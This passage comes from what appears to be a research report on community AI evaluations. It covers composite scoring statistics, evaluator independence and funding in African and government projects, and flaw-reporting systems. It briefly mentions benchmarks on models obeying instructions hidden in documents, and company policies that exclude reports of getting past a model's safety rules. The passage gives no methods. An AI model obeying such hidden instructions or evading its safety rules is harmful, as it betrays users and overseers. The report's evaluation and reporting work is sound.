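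The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error, which makes it too strict for small tests. Suppose two groups run the same 105 items on the same model with identical settings, and the variance between repeated answers to one question is 0.10, as in the earlier example. Their scores would differ by more than five points about one time in four by chance alone. It would be fairer to base the warning on whether the gap exceeds its margin of error.

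### What a verified score on Hugging Face means

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, launched Community Evals on 4 February 2026 to display everyone's evaluation scores in one place. In its announcement, the company complained that model pages, papers and evaluation platforms reported different results, which left no single source of truth.

To submit a score, a user proposes adding a small text file to the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file must include the benchmark, the task and the score, while the date, the source and notes on the set-up are optional. The score appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open, without the model author's approval, but the author can close the proposal or hide the result. Readers could discover this from the site's history of changes, but most people who glance at a leaderboard won't check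 it.

A "verified" badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, with the Inspect software, and that the file carries a valid digital token from that run. The badge protects well against invented or mistyped numbers, but it isn't evidence that the answer key is right, that the model hasn't trained on the items, or that the settings resemble ordinary use. Humanity's Last Exam was among the first benchmarks on the system, and a verified score on it can still depend on wrong answers in the answer key. Hugging Face wrote that the feature would not stop developers from training on test sets.

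Readers could easily confuse this badge with EvalEval Coalition's "verified" checkmark. *Get a verified checkmark* explains that "verified" means the results came through the submitting organisation's own account. This confirms who sent the results, but the sender may have run the test badly.

A community can add its own benchmark to Community Evals only if Hugging Face puts it on an approved list, which began with four benchmarks. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face, links each one to its full record, and flags any that conflict with scores already on the site. The tool is also limited to four benchmarks, and it skips models that have no Hugging Face page, which excludes many commercial chatbots.

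### When is an average legitimate?

Consistent records make scores comparable, but they don't show whether it makes sense to add them up. Suppose a library has T tests with n items each. Let V_T be the variance of a model's true scores from one test to another, and V_I the variance between items within a test. If the tests are a random sample of all the tests that users care about, the variance of the model's average score is

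V_T / T + V_I / (Tn).

More items shrink only the second term, while more tests shrink both. If true scores vary between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, and V_I is 0.20, the margins are:

| Library | 95% margin on the average |
|---|---|
| 10 tests with 105 items each | 6.8 points |
| 10 tests with 210 items each | 6.5 points |
| 10 tests with unlimited items | 6.2 points |
| 20 tests with 105 items each | 4.8 points |

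Doubling the length of ten tests barely reduces the margin of error, but spreading the same 2,100 items over 20 tests reduces it by nearly a third. An LLM judge's preference for one style adds an error that more items can't remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this error in the same kind of calculation.

The assumption of random sampling is hard to meet because volunteers write tests on whatever they know and care about. A library may have twenty tests on maternal health and none on land disputes. Users who care only about the tests in the library can drop V_T / T from the formula, because they are no longer treating those tests as a sample from a larger set. The average is then more precise, but it doesn't predict how a model will do on a new test.

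The scores also have to mean the same thing. A score of 70% on a mathematics test means the model answered 70% of the problems correctly, while 0.70 on Weval is an average of judges' marks, and a lenient judge can raise every model's score to 0.90. Every model also has to be run on every test, because a model that isn't run on the hard ones will get an inflated average.

A test of legal advice in Hindi and a test of mathematics in Spanish may measure nothing in common. Good advice to a tenant in Lucknow depends on Indian law, knowing which office to visit, and clear Hindi. The mathematics test requires correct reasoning and a final answer that matches the key. Suppose one model scores 80% on the legal test and 40% in mathematics, and another scores 60% on both. Both average 60%, but the tenant and a student in Lima should not treat the two models as equally good.

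Researchers can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on another, but a high correlation can mislead. Newer and larger models tend to do better on most tests, so almost any two tests will correlate if the sample runs from weak models to strong ones. A legal-aid charity is more likely to be choosing among three strong models, and the correlation among those could be close to zero.

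Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a stricter check. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b the item's difficulty. Batzner and colleagues fitted this formula separately to three benchmarks in their collection. Fitting it to both the Hindi and the Spanish test, with one θ per model, would show whether a single ability explains the results. If some models do much better in Hindi law than their θ predicts, and do so again on fresh items, the tests measure different things and one number will misdescribe those models.

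### One score or separate results?

Supporters of a composite score have practical reasons. Small tests are noisy, and pooling them reduces the noise. The Collective Intelligence Project also expects developers to take a gap more seriously when it appears across hundreds of tests. The policy officials whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time for technical detail and wanted a clear conclusion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) goes beyond a simple average by fitting one statistical model to scores from many benchmarks, which puts them on a common scale.

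Combining tests requires deciding how much each one counts, and that decision can be made by accident. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves practically doubles its weight. A group that published its health test as five short ones would gain influence over the combined score without adding any questions. A combined score can also hide the failure that a community set out to expose. If a model scores 85% on nine tests and 35% on a tenth in the community's language, its average is 80%, which looks fine despite the poor result in that language.

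Publishing only separate results also has a drawback, because a score based on one or two problems is almost pure noise. Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse each sub-task separately, since items from different sub-tasks don't come from one population. But they also point out that FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, divides about 300 problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

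A sensible minimum is to let readers trace any composite back to its parts. Reuel and colleagues do this by giving every score a path, from a family of benchmarks down to a single subset and measure. That still leaves a charity with two numbers that may disagree, but it can combine them. Suppose model B leads model A by 4 points on average over all tests, but trails it by 6 points on the charity's own test. The best estimate of B's lead for the charity's purposes is

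average lead + w × (local lead − average lead), with w = V_L / (V_L + V_I / n),

where V_L is the variance of true local leads around the average and n is the number of local items. The table assumes 105 items, a precisely known average lead, and 0.21 for V_I, which follows from Wang's rule.

| How far true local leads typically depart from the average | Weight on the local result | Estimated lead of B |
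|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.17 | +2.3 points |
| 5 points | 0.56 | −1.6 points |
| 10 points | 0.83 | −4.3 points |

Given the same scores, the charity should choose B if local differences are small and A if they are large. The disagreement over composites is therefore largely about the size of V_L, which researchers can measure.

Researchers could ask groups in eight languages to write tests on the same five subjects, making 40 tests of 200 checkable items each. Ten models of similar overall strength would answer every item three times under the same settings. The researchers would use half of each test to choose a model for that community in three ways: by the average over all 40 tests, by the local result alone, and by the weighted formula. They would then score the chosen models on the other half, to avoid mistaking luck in the first half for local strength. A single community's results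 would be too noisy to interpret, but over 40 communities the average difference between two ways of choosing would have a margin of error of about two points.

If models chosen locally did no better than the model with the highest composite score, communities could rely on that score and would not need to rank models on their own tests. If the locally chosen models did clearly better, a library should present separate results first. The answer may also differ between subjects and languages. For example, models might rank in the same order across all eight languages within each subject, but in a different order for law than for mathematics. It would then be legitimate to average each subject's results over languages, but not to average over subjects.

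## Who controls and pays for a community evaluation, and can it be repeated?

A charity that uses its own test to pick a chatbot has to run the test again whenever a developer releases a better chatbot. To do so, it needs access to the model, computing power, staff, money and permission to publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among ten government testing bodies, which agree that evaluations should in principle be repeatable but admit that evaluators have limited money, people and time.

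Anyone can question a released chatbot and read its replies. Some tests need more access, such as a version without safety filters, a look at the model's internal workings, or an unreleased version. Only the developer can provide these, unless it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). A group with the weights can keep a copy and rerun its test for as long as it has a big enough computer.

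Computing is often a small part of the cost of an evaluation. Suppose a group with Samiksha's 810 health questions tests ten new models a year. One human rating per answer would cost Rs. 162,000 a year at the pilot's rate. A half-time coordinator would cost Rs. 180,000, if a full-time one earns Rs. 30,000 a month. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that developers charge for) and a million tokens cost $15, the answers would cost about $12 per model. That comes to about Rs. 10,000 a year, or 3% of the total. Tests in which models work as agents over many steps can cost far more.

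Money doesn't always bring in staff. METR, an American non-profit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, was struggling to hire enough researchers in September 2026 despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Twelve African projects

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examines who controlled these resources in twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. A team has design authority if it decides what to test, which harms and measures count, how to score the answers and what the findings mean. A team that only contributes tasks or translations under someone else's rules has partial design authority. A team has infrastructure authority if it controls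 the computing, data, funding and model access, and no provider can withdraw them at will during the funded period. By this rule, a foundation's grant counts as the team's own resource, while a company's free credits count as partial control.

The researchers then graded each team's independence, meaning its ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval. The projects fell into three configurations.

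In an *extractive collaboration*, African participants supply data or labour to an evaluation that others design and run. Hospitals in five African countries gave a Barcelona team fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients. The team trained its model on Spanish data and did all the analysis in Spain. Its paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but none of them with design or analysis. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so hardware didn't keep the hospitals out of the analysis.

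In *dependent innovation*, African researchers lead the design of a test but need someone else's resources to run or continue it. For example, Masakhane, an African research community, built Uhura by translating two English benchmarks into six African languages. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their developer interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors also worked for OpenAI. The team published its results, but either company could have ended the team's access to its models.

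*Constrained independence* means that a team leads the design and controls at least part of the infrastructure, but lacks the resources to expand or continue. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end processors, and the foundation had no say in the design.

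| Project | Subject | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test (Kenya's part) | Harmful answers in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Joint agent test (Kenya's part) | Data leaks, fraud, hacking | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech audit | Cultural bias in medical answers | External | External | Not assessed |
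| Barcelona study | Fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science and truthfulness | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three translated tasks in 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala's critique | OpenAI's medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
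| Rwandan review | AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets | African-led | African-led | High |

Teams with authority over design but not infrastructure never gained more than partial independence. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, a South African university project, had authority over both and reached a high level of independence.

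The researchers studied only twelve cases, which they selected from more than 200 candidate sources and don't present as representative. They worked from public documents, so they couldn't distinguish a right or resource that nobody wrote down from one that never existed. They also concede that the result is partly built into their definitions, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test.

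The coding adds some doubt. Adan and colleagues say they treat provider credits as partial control, and they code Lelapa, which used free Microsoft credits, that way. But they code Uhura and AfroBench, which also relied on credits, as having no control. The reason may be that Lelapa tested its own model, while the other two needed access to models that companies owned. But if Uhura, AfroBench and the similarly funded IrokoBench were recoded as "partial", the only projects with design authority and no infrastructure authority would be the two that ran no models.

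The two highly independent teams also had an easier task than most community evaluators. Sunbird trained the models it tested, and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones on university computers and rented machines. A group that tests a company's closed chatbot cannot fully control access to it, so the group can probably reach only partial independence. The group can still publish unwelcome results, but the company can stop it from repeating the test.

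### Ten government institutes

Weak authority might simply reflect poverty. To check, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government institutes, most of them from rich countries, in three joint testing exercises. This gave one record per institute per exercise, or 29 in total because the United States missed the last one. Seven of the records contain almost no information, because the report on the November 2024 pilot names only its three leaders.

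The institutes that led an exercise always ran models themselves. In the multilingual and cybersecurity exercise of February 2025, only one of the seven other institutes did. In the exercise on AI agents that July, four of the seven others did. One of the four was the EU AI Office, which ran tests without designing any part of them. This is a fourth configuration, *execution without design*.

Kenya's role in the design grew between those two exercises, from rating and analysing answers in Kiswahili to building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them under its own framework, and nothing in the published records gives Kenya the right to rerun them. There is no record of Canada running models either, and Canada is a rich country, so low income can't be the whole explanation, though the documents don't show whether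 either country wanted to run the tests.

Adan and colleagues point out that AI judges in the agent exercise disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India took no part and Kenya controlled no infrastructure, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the judges. The multilingual exercise fits this pattern less well. Its AI judge disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of the time), even though Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests.

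### Evidence that arrives after release

None of the twelve African projects documents access to a model before its release, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release it. Testing is most useful to that decision when developers can fix a fault and test again before release, a cycle that an evaluation specialist describes in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some government institutes test models before release, but community groups normally start after a model is public. Their results can still influence an update, the next model or a clinic's choice of chatbot.

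Early access alone wouldn't solve this, because a new community test takes too long to build. Samiksha's pilot ran for three months. If a developer opened a model to outsiders for one week, a group would need its questions, rubric and raters ready beforehand. Rating 810 answers at three minutes each takes about 40 hours, so five trained raters could finish in a day or two. A group that can repeat its test quickly could therefore also use early access.

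Groups that get early access to a model can also lose the freedom to publish. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to its note *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Terms have since improved for some evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees and gave up the right to block their reports, except for narrow categories of information such as customer data. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but those in the lowest, who carry out narrow reviews, need Anthropic's permission. A small charity with one test on maternal health would most likely start in the lowest tier.

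### AEF-1 and volunteer groups

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, which the Collective Intelligence Project helped to set up, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be able to put open-ended questions to the model, with enough computing power to explore and repeat tests and enough time to be thorough. They decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. The developer must not "exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. AEF-1 also covers openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information.

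SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped write the standard, has described how it applies these rules. It names the model versions it had access to and says in its report if that access was inadequate. A developer sees the report early and can point out confidential business information, but can't have a result removed just because it is unflattering. SecureBio keeps some test items private and says which ones.

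A volunteer student group like AI4Math can question released models freely, choose its own methods and publish its scoring. It can also withhold some test items to prevent contamination, as long as it discloses this. Computing is manageable for short text questions but harder for tests of agents. The group can't run tests that require a model without its safety filters unless the developer agrees.

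People who can build an evaluation often work in the industry, so conflicts of interest need some care. One item on AEF-1's checklist is whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Uhura has co-authors at OpenAI, so the answer there would be yes, but a volunteer group can manage disclosure.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist is too lenient because it covers only simultaneous employment, which leaves out a job that ended last month or a pending job offer. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and a community group could adopt a similar rule at almost no cost.

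Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented every AEF-1 condition. They acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would, and note that most of the organisations that drafted the standard already had the infrastructure to meet it. The bigger gap for repetition is that AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation, so a group can meet every condition with credits that expire before it can repeat the work.

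### Who pays

| Source | Effect on independence | Effect on continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation grants | The developer has no say, but the funder may set conditions | End with the grant, though some last several years |
| Developer credits | The company under test can refuse the next application | Tied to a project or a fixed amount |
| Public or university computing | No developer can withdraw it, but it can't run closed models | Lasts while the institution keeps offering it |
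| Fees from developers | The evaluator has a reason to please its client | Last while developers want the service |

Grants give a group the most freedom from developers, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Funders' conditions can also affect the test. The Lacuna Fund, which supported IrokoBench, requires open data. That lets others reuse the questions, but makes it easier for the questions to end up in a model's training data. Donors may also have their own interests, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets them hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

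Adan and colleagues checked the published terms of the credit programmes behind the African projects. None renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench drew on five short-term sources of support, including a dataset grant, computing credits and a model-access programme.

Having several funders makes a project more secure only if one can replace another. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of renewing every year, independently of the others. A project with one funder has a 0.7³ = 34% chance of getting through three renewals. If it has two funders and needs both, the chance is 0.49³ = 12%. If either would be enough, and the group can apply to both every year, the chance is 0.91³ = 75%. A project that needs five different things from five funders is therefore more fragile than its number of funders suggests.

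SAfriSenti comes closest to the public option. It used university hardware and some paid cloud services, and had no specific funding. It relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited the size of the dataset. Public computing would suit a community that tests open models, but one that wants to test ChatGPT still depends on OpenAI for access.

Evaluators disagree about taking money from developers. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but uses access and tokens that companies provide, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, discloses these payments, and refuses any that depend on the results. Arena, the public voting site, sells evaluations to developers. Even if a fee doesn't depend on the results, future fees can still depend on the client coming back, so these rules reduce the pressure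 to please developers but don't remove it.

### Is developers' help the only route to scale?

The case for relying on developers is that they own the models, control early access and have far more money than most charities. If foundations can't support hundreds of groups year after year, developers are the obvious alternative. Tech Policy Press proposes that companies pool money in a common fund, so that an evaluator isn't paid directly by the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund.

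Critics reply that such help makes evaluators dependent on the company. Evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings for fear of losing access the next year, even if the company censors no one. Adan and colleagues base this argument on earlier scholarship, and Bak-Coleman illustrates it with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report because he hopes for a job and another invitation. None of the twelve African case descriptions reports a company suppressing a finding, so the effect is plausible but not demonstrated. It would also be hard to detect in documents, because researchers rarely record the tests they decided not to run.

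In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories, including the Collective Intelligence Project's executive director, ask that evaluators who work closely with developers be protected from retaliation and keep their funding after unflattering findings. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no single funder be essential to an evaluator and that companies hold no seats on its board.

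Only developers can give access to a model before release or to a closed model's workings. But the free credits they usually offer cover little of the cost of rerunning a text-based test on released models. In the Samiksha-sized example, credits would cover 3% of the yearly cost and leave the raters and coordinator unpaid. A developer that wanted community tests to last could put several years' money into an independent fund that pays local staff. Separately, it could promise access and a right to publish in writing. Adan and colleagues recommend similar terms for joint exercises, including direct access to models and the right to keep using the tools that participants helped build.

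### Following projects until they stop

We can't tell from the twelve African projects which kind of support lasts, because the sample leaves out groups that gave up before publishing. Researchers would need to enrol projects at the start. They could register 200 community evaluations as each publishes its first results or wins its first funding, then check on each every six months for five years.

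A project would count as active if it had tested a newly released model within the past year, not merely if its website still loaded. At each check, the researchers would record who paid for staff and computing, who could withdraw access, whether anyone had to approve publication, and how many of the original staff remained. When a project stopped, they would ask why, to distinguish failures, such as a group running out of credits, from cases where the test was no longer needed, such as a clinic that had already chosen its chatbot.

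If n projects are alive at the start of a year and d stop during it, the share that survives several years is

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

If 80 of 200 projects stop in the first year and 30 of the remaining 120 stop in the second, 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% survive both years. With 50 projects for each of the four ways of paying, the margin of error on the difference between two survival rates would be up to 20 percentage points, so only large differences would be clear. Funders also pick promising projects, which might have lasted without the funding. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed the same grant or credits would reduce that bias.

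Judging projects only by whether they survive could reward the wrong ones, since a group might last by avoiding anything that annoys its sponsor. The researchers should keep every version of each test and note which questions groups remove. They should also compare how often groups publish poor results for their sponsor's models and for other companies' models. If groups with developer credits lasted longer but dropped more of the questions that their sponsor's models failed, the credits would have helped the groups continue but made them less independent.

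## How do community findings reach the people who train models?

A group that can keep running its test still needs someone at a developer to see the results and act on them. The developer may run the group's benchmark itself while it prepares a model, or the group may send in a flaw report, a structured account of one particular failure. Samiksha's health experts, for instance, could turn their objection to home remedies beside urgent medical advice into 200 test items and hope that developers run them. Or they could send a few of the worst answers to each company and ask for a fix. (Some developers also work with local groups directly, as Anthropic does with Karya.)

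### Why developers run other people's tests

Developers can't write a test for everything people might ask a model to do. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that publish their models' weights. Between a model's first large training run and its release, these teams worked mostly in private, but they relied heavily on outsiders for evaluation. An interviewee from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, wanted to test a full range of abilities but said it was "impossible for us to develop all the benchmarks by ourselves".

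Outside tests can also show whether a developer has tuned a model too closely to the benchmarks used to monitor training. Hugging Face's team checked for this by testing its SmolLM model partly on benchmarks the team had not looked at during training. A community test would suit this purpose well because the developer had no part in writing it.

Open projects sometimes learn from outsiders who never sent them a benchmark or a report. Independent researchers found that certain rare pieces of text make models fail in strange but repeatable ways, and traced the problem at least partly to vocabulary that the models had hardly seen in training. Anyone could check this explanation on the models of Ai2, an American research institute that publishes its training data. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, whose training data they can't see. An Ai2 developer said the finding led to a line of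 work that "made our models better".

These interviews show why a developer might want community tests, but not how often developers use tests written by students or health workers. Linåker and colleagues recruited some of their interviewees through personal networks, and companies with closed models may behave differently.

### Which outside tests appear in release reports?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report with its scores. For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) read 61 of these reports, published between January 2022 and November 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers. The reports named 190 different benchmarks, but the researchers counted a benchmark as being in sustained use only if it appeared in at least five reports.

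For 2026, Wang and colleagues took the benchmarks for their audit partly from the release reports of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models. They kept a benchmark only if at least two of the five reports named it, assuming that developers who independently choose the same test take it seriously. But developers also have a reason to run whatever their rivals ran, because they want to compare their models with their rivals'. A new community test starts at a disadvantage because no rival has a score on it. Its makers can reduce this disadvantage by testing all the leading models themselves and publishing the results with the test.

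Neither AI4Math nor Samiksha is among the audit's 168 benchmarks. Their absence is weak evidence that developers ignore them, especially for Samiksha, because the audit left out tests with subjective grading.

Tests that many outsiders helped to write can appear in the reports developers publish with new models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes that recent reports favour Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions) and the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions through an open call, but it accepted only hard academic ones, so developers' interest in it doesn't show whether they would run a test of farming advice in Kannada.

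Developers also drop tests. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although Indian models do best on these tests. Often the test has become too easy, but the developer may also have skipped it to save money, or run it and kept the result private, so a missing score doesn't mean that the model did badly. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer reliably separate the best models, including 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years. A community may therefore have only a short time to get a developer's attention with its test.

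A developer may also stop trusting a test. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, from its internal evaluations and cited two of its tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor had flagged major faults in both tasks without seeing OpenAI's explanation.

### Working code and well-known authors

A developer that wants to run an outside test may find that its code doesn't work. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every benchmark published between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024 on three kinds of safety failure: obeying instructions hidden in a document, giving answers that a model's safety rules forbid, and inventing facts. They found 31. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark by following its instructions, with a limit of four hours, and the team counted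 the better attempt.

Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes. Another nine ran after repairs, three didn't run at all, and seven had no code to try. Those that ran took about two hours on average to debug and execute. The most common faults were mismatched versions of other software and paths to files that didn't exist. Only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide. If two developers repair the same test in different ways, they may get different scores for reasons unrelated to their models.

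Chu and colleagues then asked which benchmarks became popular, using citations per day as their main measure. Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had more citations than those with no accessible code. The comparison between code that ran unmodified and code that needed repairs was inconclusive. Popularity had no significant link with regular maintenance or with code quality, as measured by automatic checks of programming standards.

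Citation rate was much more strongly linked to author prominence. It correlated at 0.71 with the h-index of a benchmark's best-known author, which measures how many widely cited papers that person has written. Famous authors' code was no better than other people's. They may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may write better tests, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

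Citations are a poor measure of use by developers because a researcher can cite a benchmark without running it, and an engineer who runs one every week may never publish anything. Chu and colleagues also counted GitHub stars, which people can give without running the benchmark. The two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.47. Chu and colleagues used them because no central record shows which benchmarks evaluators run. Release reports are better evidence, but they contain only the scores that developers chose to publish.

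A charity can't easily recruit a famous author, but it can ask a stranger to install its test on a new computer, then fix whatever goes wrong. It could also build the test on Inspect, which many evaluators already use. Neither step guarantees that a developer will run the test, but a mildly interested developer probably won't spend two hours repairing a broken one.

### How someone files a flaw report

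A low benchmark score shows that a model has a weakness, but an engineer also needs specific examples to find the cause. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that identifies the system, describes the failure and when it occurred, lists the steps to reproduce it, notes any policy it violates and includes labels to help set priorities. They also recommend stating how often the failure occurs across relevant prompts.

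The rate matters because models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a model suggests a home remedy in 15% of its answers to a question about an emergency. If an engineer tries to reproduce the failure k times, the chance of never seeing it is

(1 − 0.15)ᵏ.

The chance of seeing no bad answer is 85% for one try, 20% for ten and 4% for twenty. An engineer who tries once or twice could honestly conclude that nothing is wrong. A community that has already run a test can report the failure rate along with the worst answers, so the two routes work well together.

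When a report arrives, the developer decides whether the company accepts reports about that kind of failure, how serious the failure is and which team should handle it. Developers say they need to know the exact version of the model, whether the person used a website, an app or the developer interface, and where the person was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so staff may have to write back for these details before they can start.

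Many failures affect several companies' models, but a company that receives a report rarely passes it on to its competitors. Someone who wants to warn a dozen organisations might need a day or more to fill in the forms. Some researchers don't report at all, because they can't find the right address or because a company's terms of service might forbid the testing that revealed the problem. Longpre and Appel therefore want developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and they propose an independent centre that would forward reports to everyone affected.

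### FLARE-AI and the single form

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures, run by developers, security agencies and public incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and each developer's form covered only that developer's products. Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built an open-source form that can send one report to several recipients.

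The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and people can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. The software then produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read, and suggests recipients based on the model involved. People choose among developers, security bodies and incident databases, and can also download the report and send it themselves.

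FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including behaviour that breaks no written rule but has undesirable effects. A Bengali speaker in Kolkata could report a model that recommended a Bangladeshi payment service. Each recipient would still decide whether to act on the report.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announces the system's release on 1 July as a demonstration. At that stage, the system delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The announcement does not give the number of reports filed, and the paper leaves the system's effect on reporting and on how quickly reports are handled to later research. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form.

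Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European, and none was a local health or legal-aid group like those in Samiksha. In a small trial, such groups could each report ten failures through FLARE-AI and ten through developers' own forms. Researchers could record how long each report took and whether the recipient had to ask for missing information.

### Which failures companies accept

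Companies can receive a report and still refuse to treat it as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 64% had a channel for reports: 40% offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% of the 264 expressly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

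Companies that provide models did better, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% having no reporting channel. The full sample includes many firms that sell data-analysis tools or applications built on other companies' models, and it gives a small firm the same weight as Google. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies were changing them quickly. Still, a clinic using a chatbot from a small firm may have nobody to report to except the developer of the underlying model, and may not know which model that is.

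Companies were much more willing to accept security failures than bad answers.

| Kind of failure | Times policies accepted it | Times policies excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting past a model's safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

In explaining these exclusions, eight companies said that such failures had too little demonstrable impact, seven regarded them as expected behaviour, and five said they couldn't reproduce them. Amazon, for example, saw "no clear application security impact" in failures such as invented facts. Security teams have some reason to exclude these failures. They can fix a flaw that exposes private data, but correcting a model's medical advice may require new training data and a different team. A few companies, including Google,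 have a separate channel for problems that their security programmes don't cover.

Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues studied involved content safety, the area where companies' policies were least open to reports. Nearly all of Samiksha's findings concern content too. A report on the home-remedy problem has a fair chance of acceptance if it explains how the failure could harm a patient and how often it occurs. A report about the wrong payment service would be harder to get accepted, because the answer exposes no data and breaks no safety rule.

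### Good scores sell models, but flaws cost money

Developers can advertise a high score, but a safety finding gives them work to do, and admitting the problem may bring bad publicity. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

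However, interviewees said that companies do test intensively for offensive or toxic answers, because these threaten their reputations. The interviewee who described the business motives said that bias received some attention but was "not a priority right now". This suggests that an embarrassing failure gets more attention than a less visible one that gives some people worse service. A community might therefore get a faster response by publishing its finding, although a public dispute could also end its access to the developer.

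The same researchers scored 186 release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how much detail they gave about seven social effects, such as bias and privacy. A score of 0 meant no mention of the effect, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results, and 3 results with enough context to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, below the score for a vague mention, and outsiders' work averaged 2.64. The comparison is unfair to developers, because a release report got a zero for every effect it left out, while an outside study was included because it had evaluated one of them.

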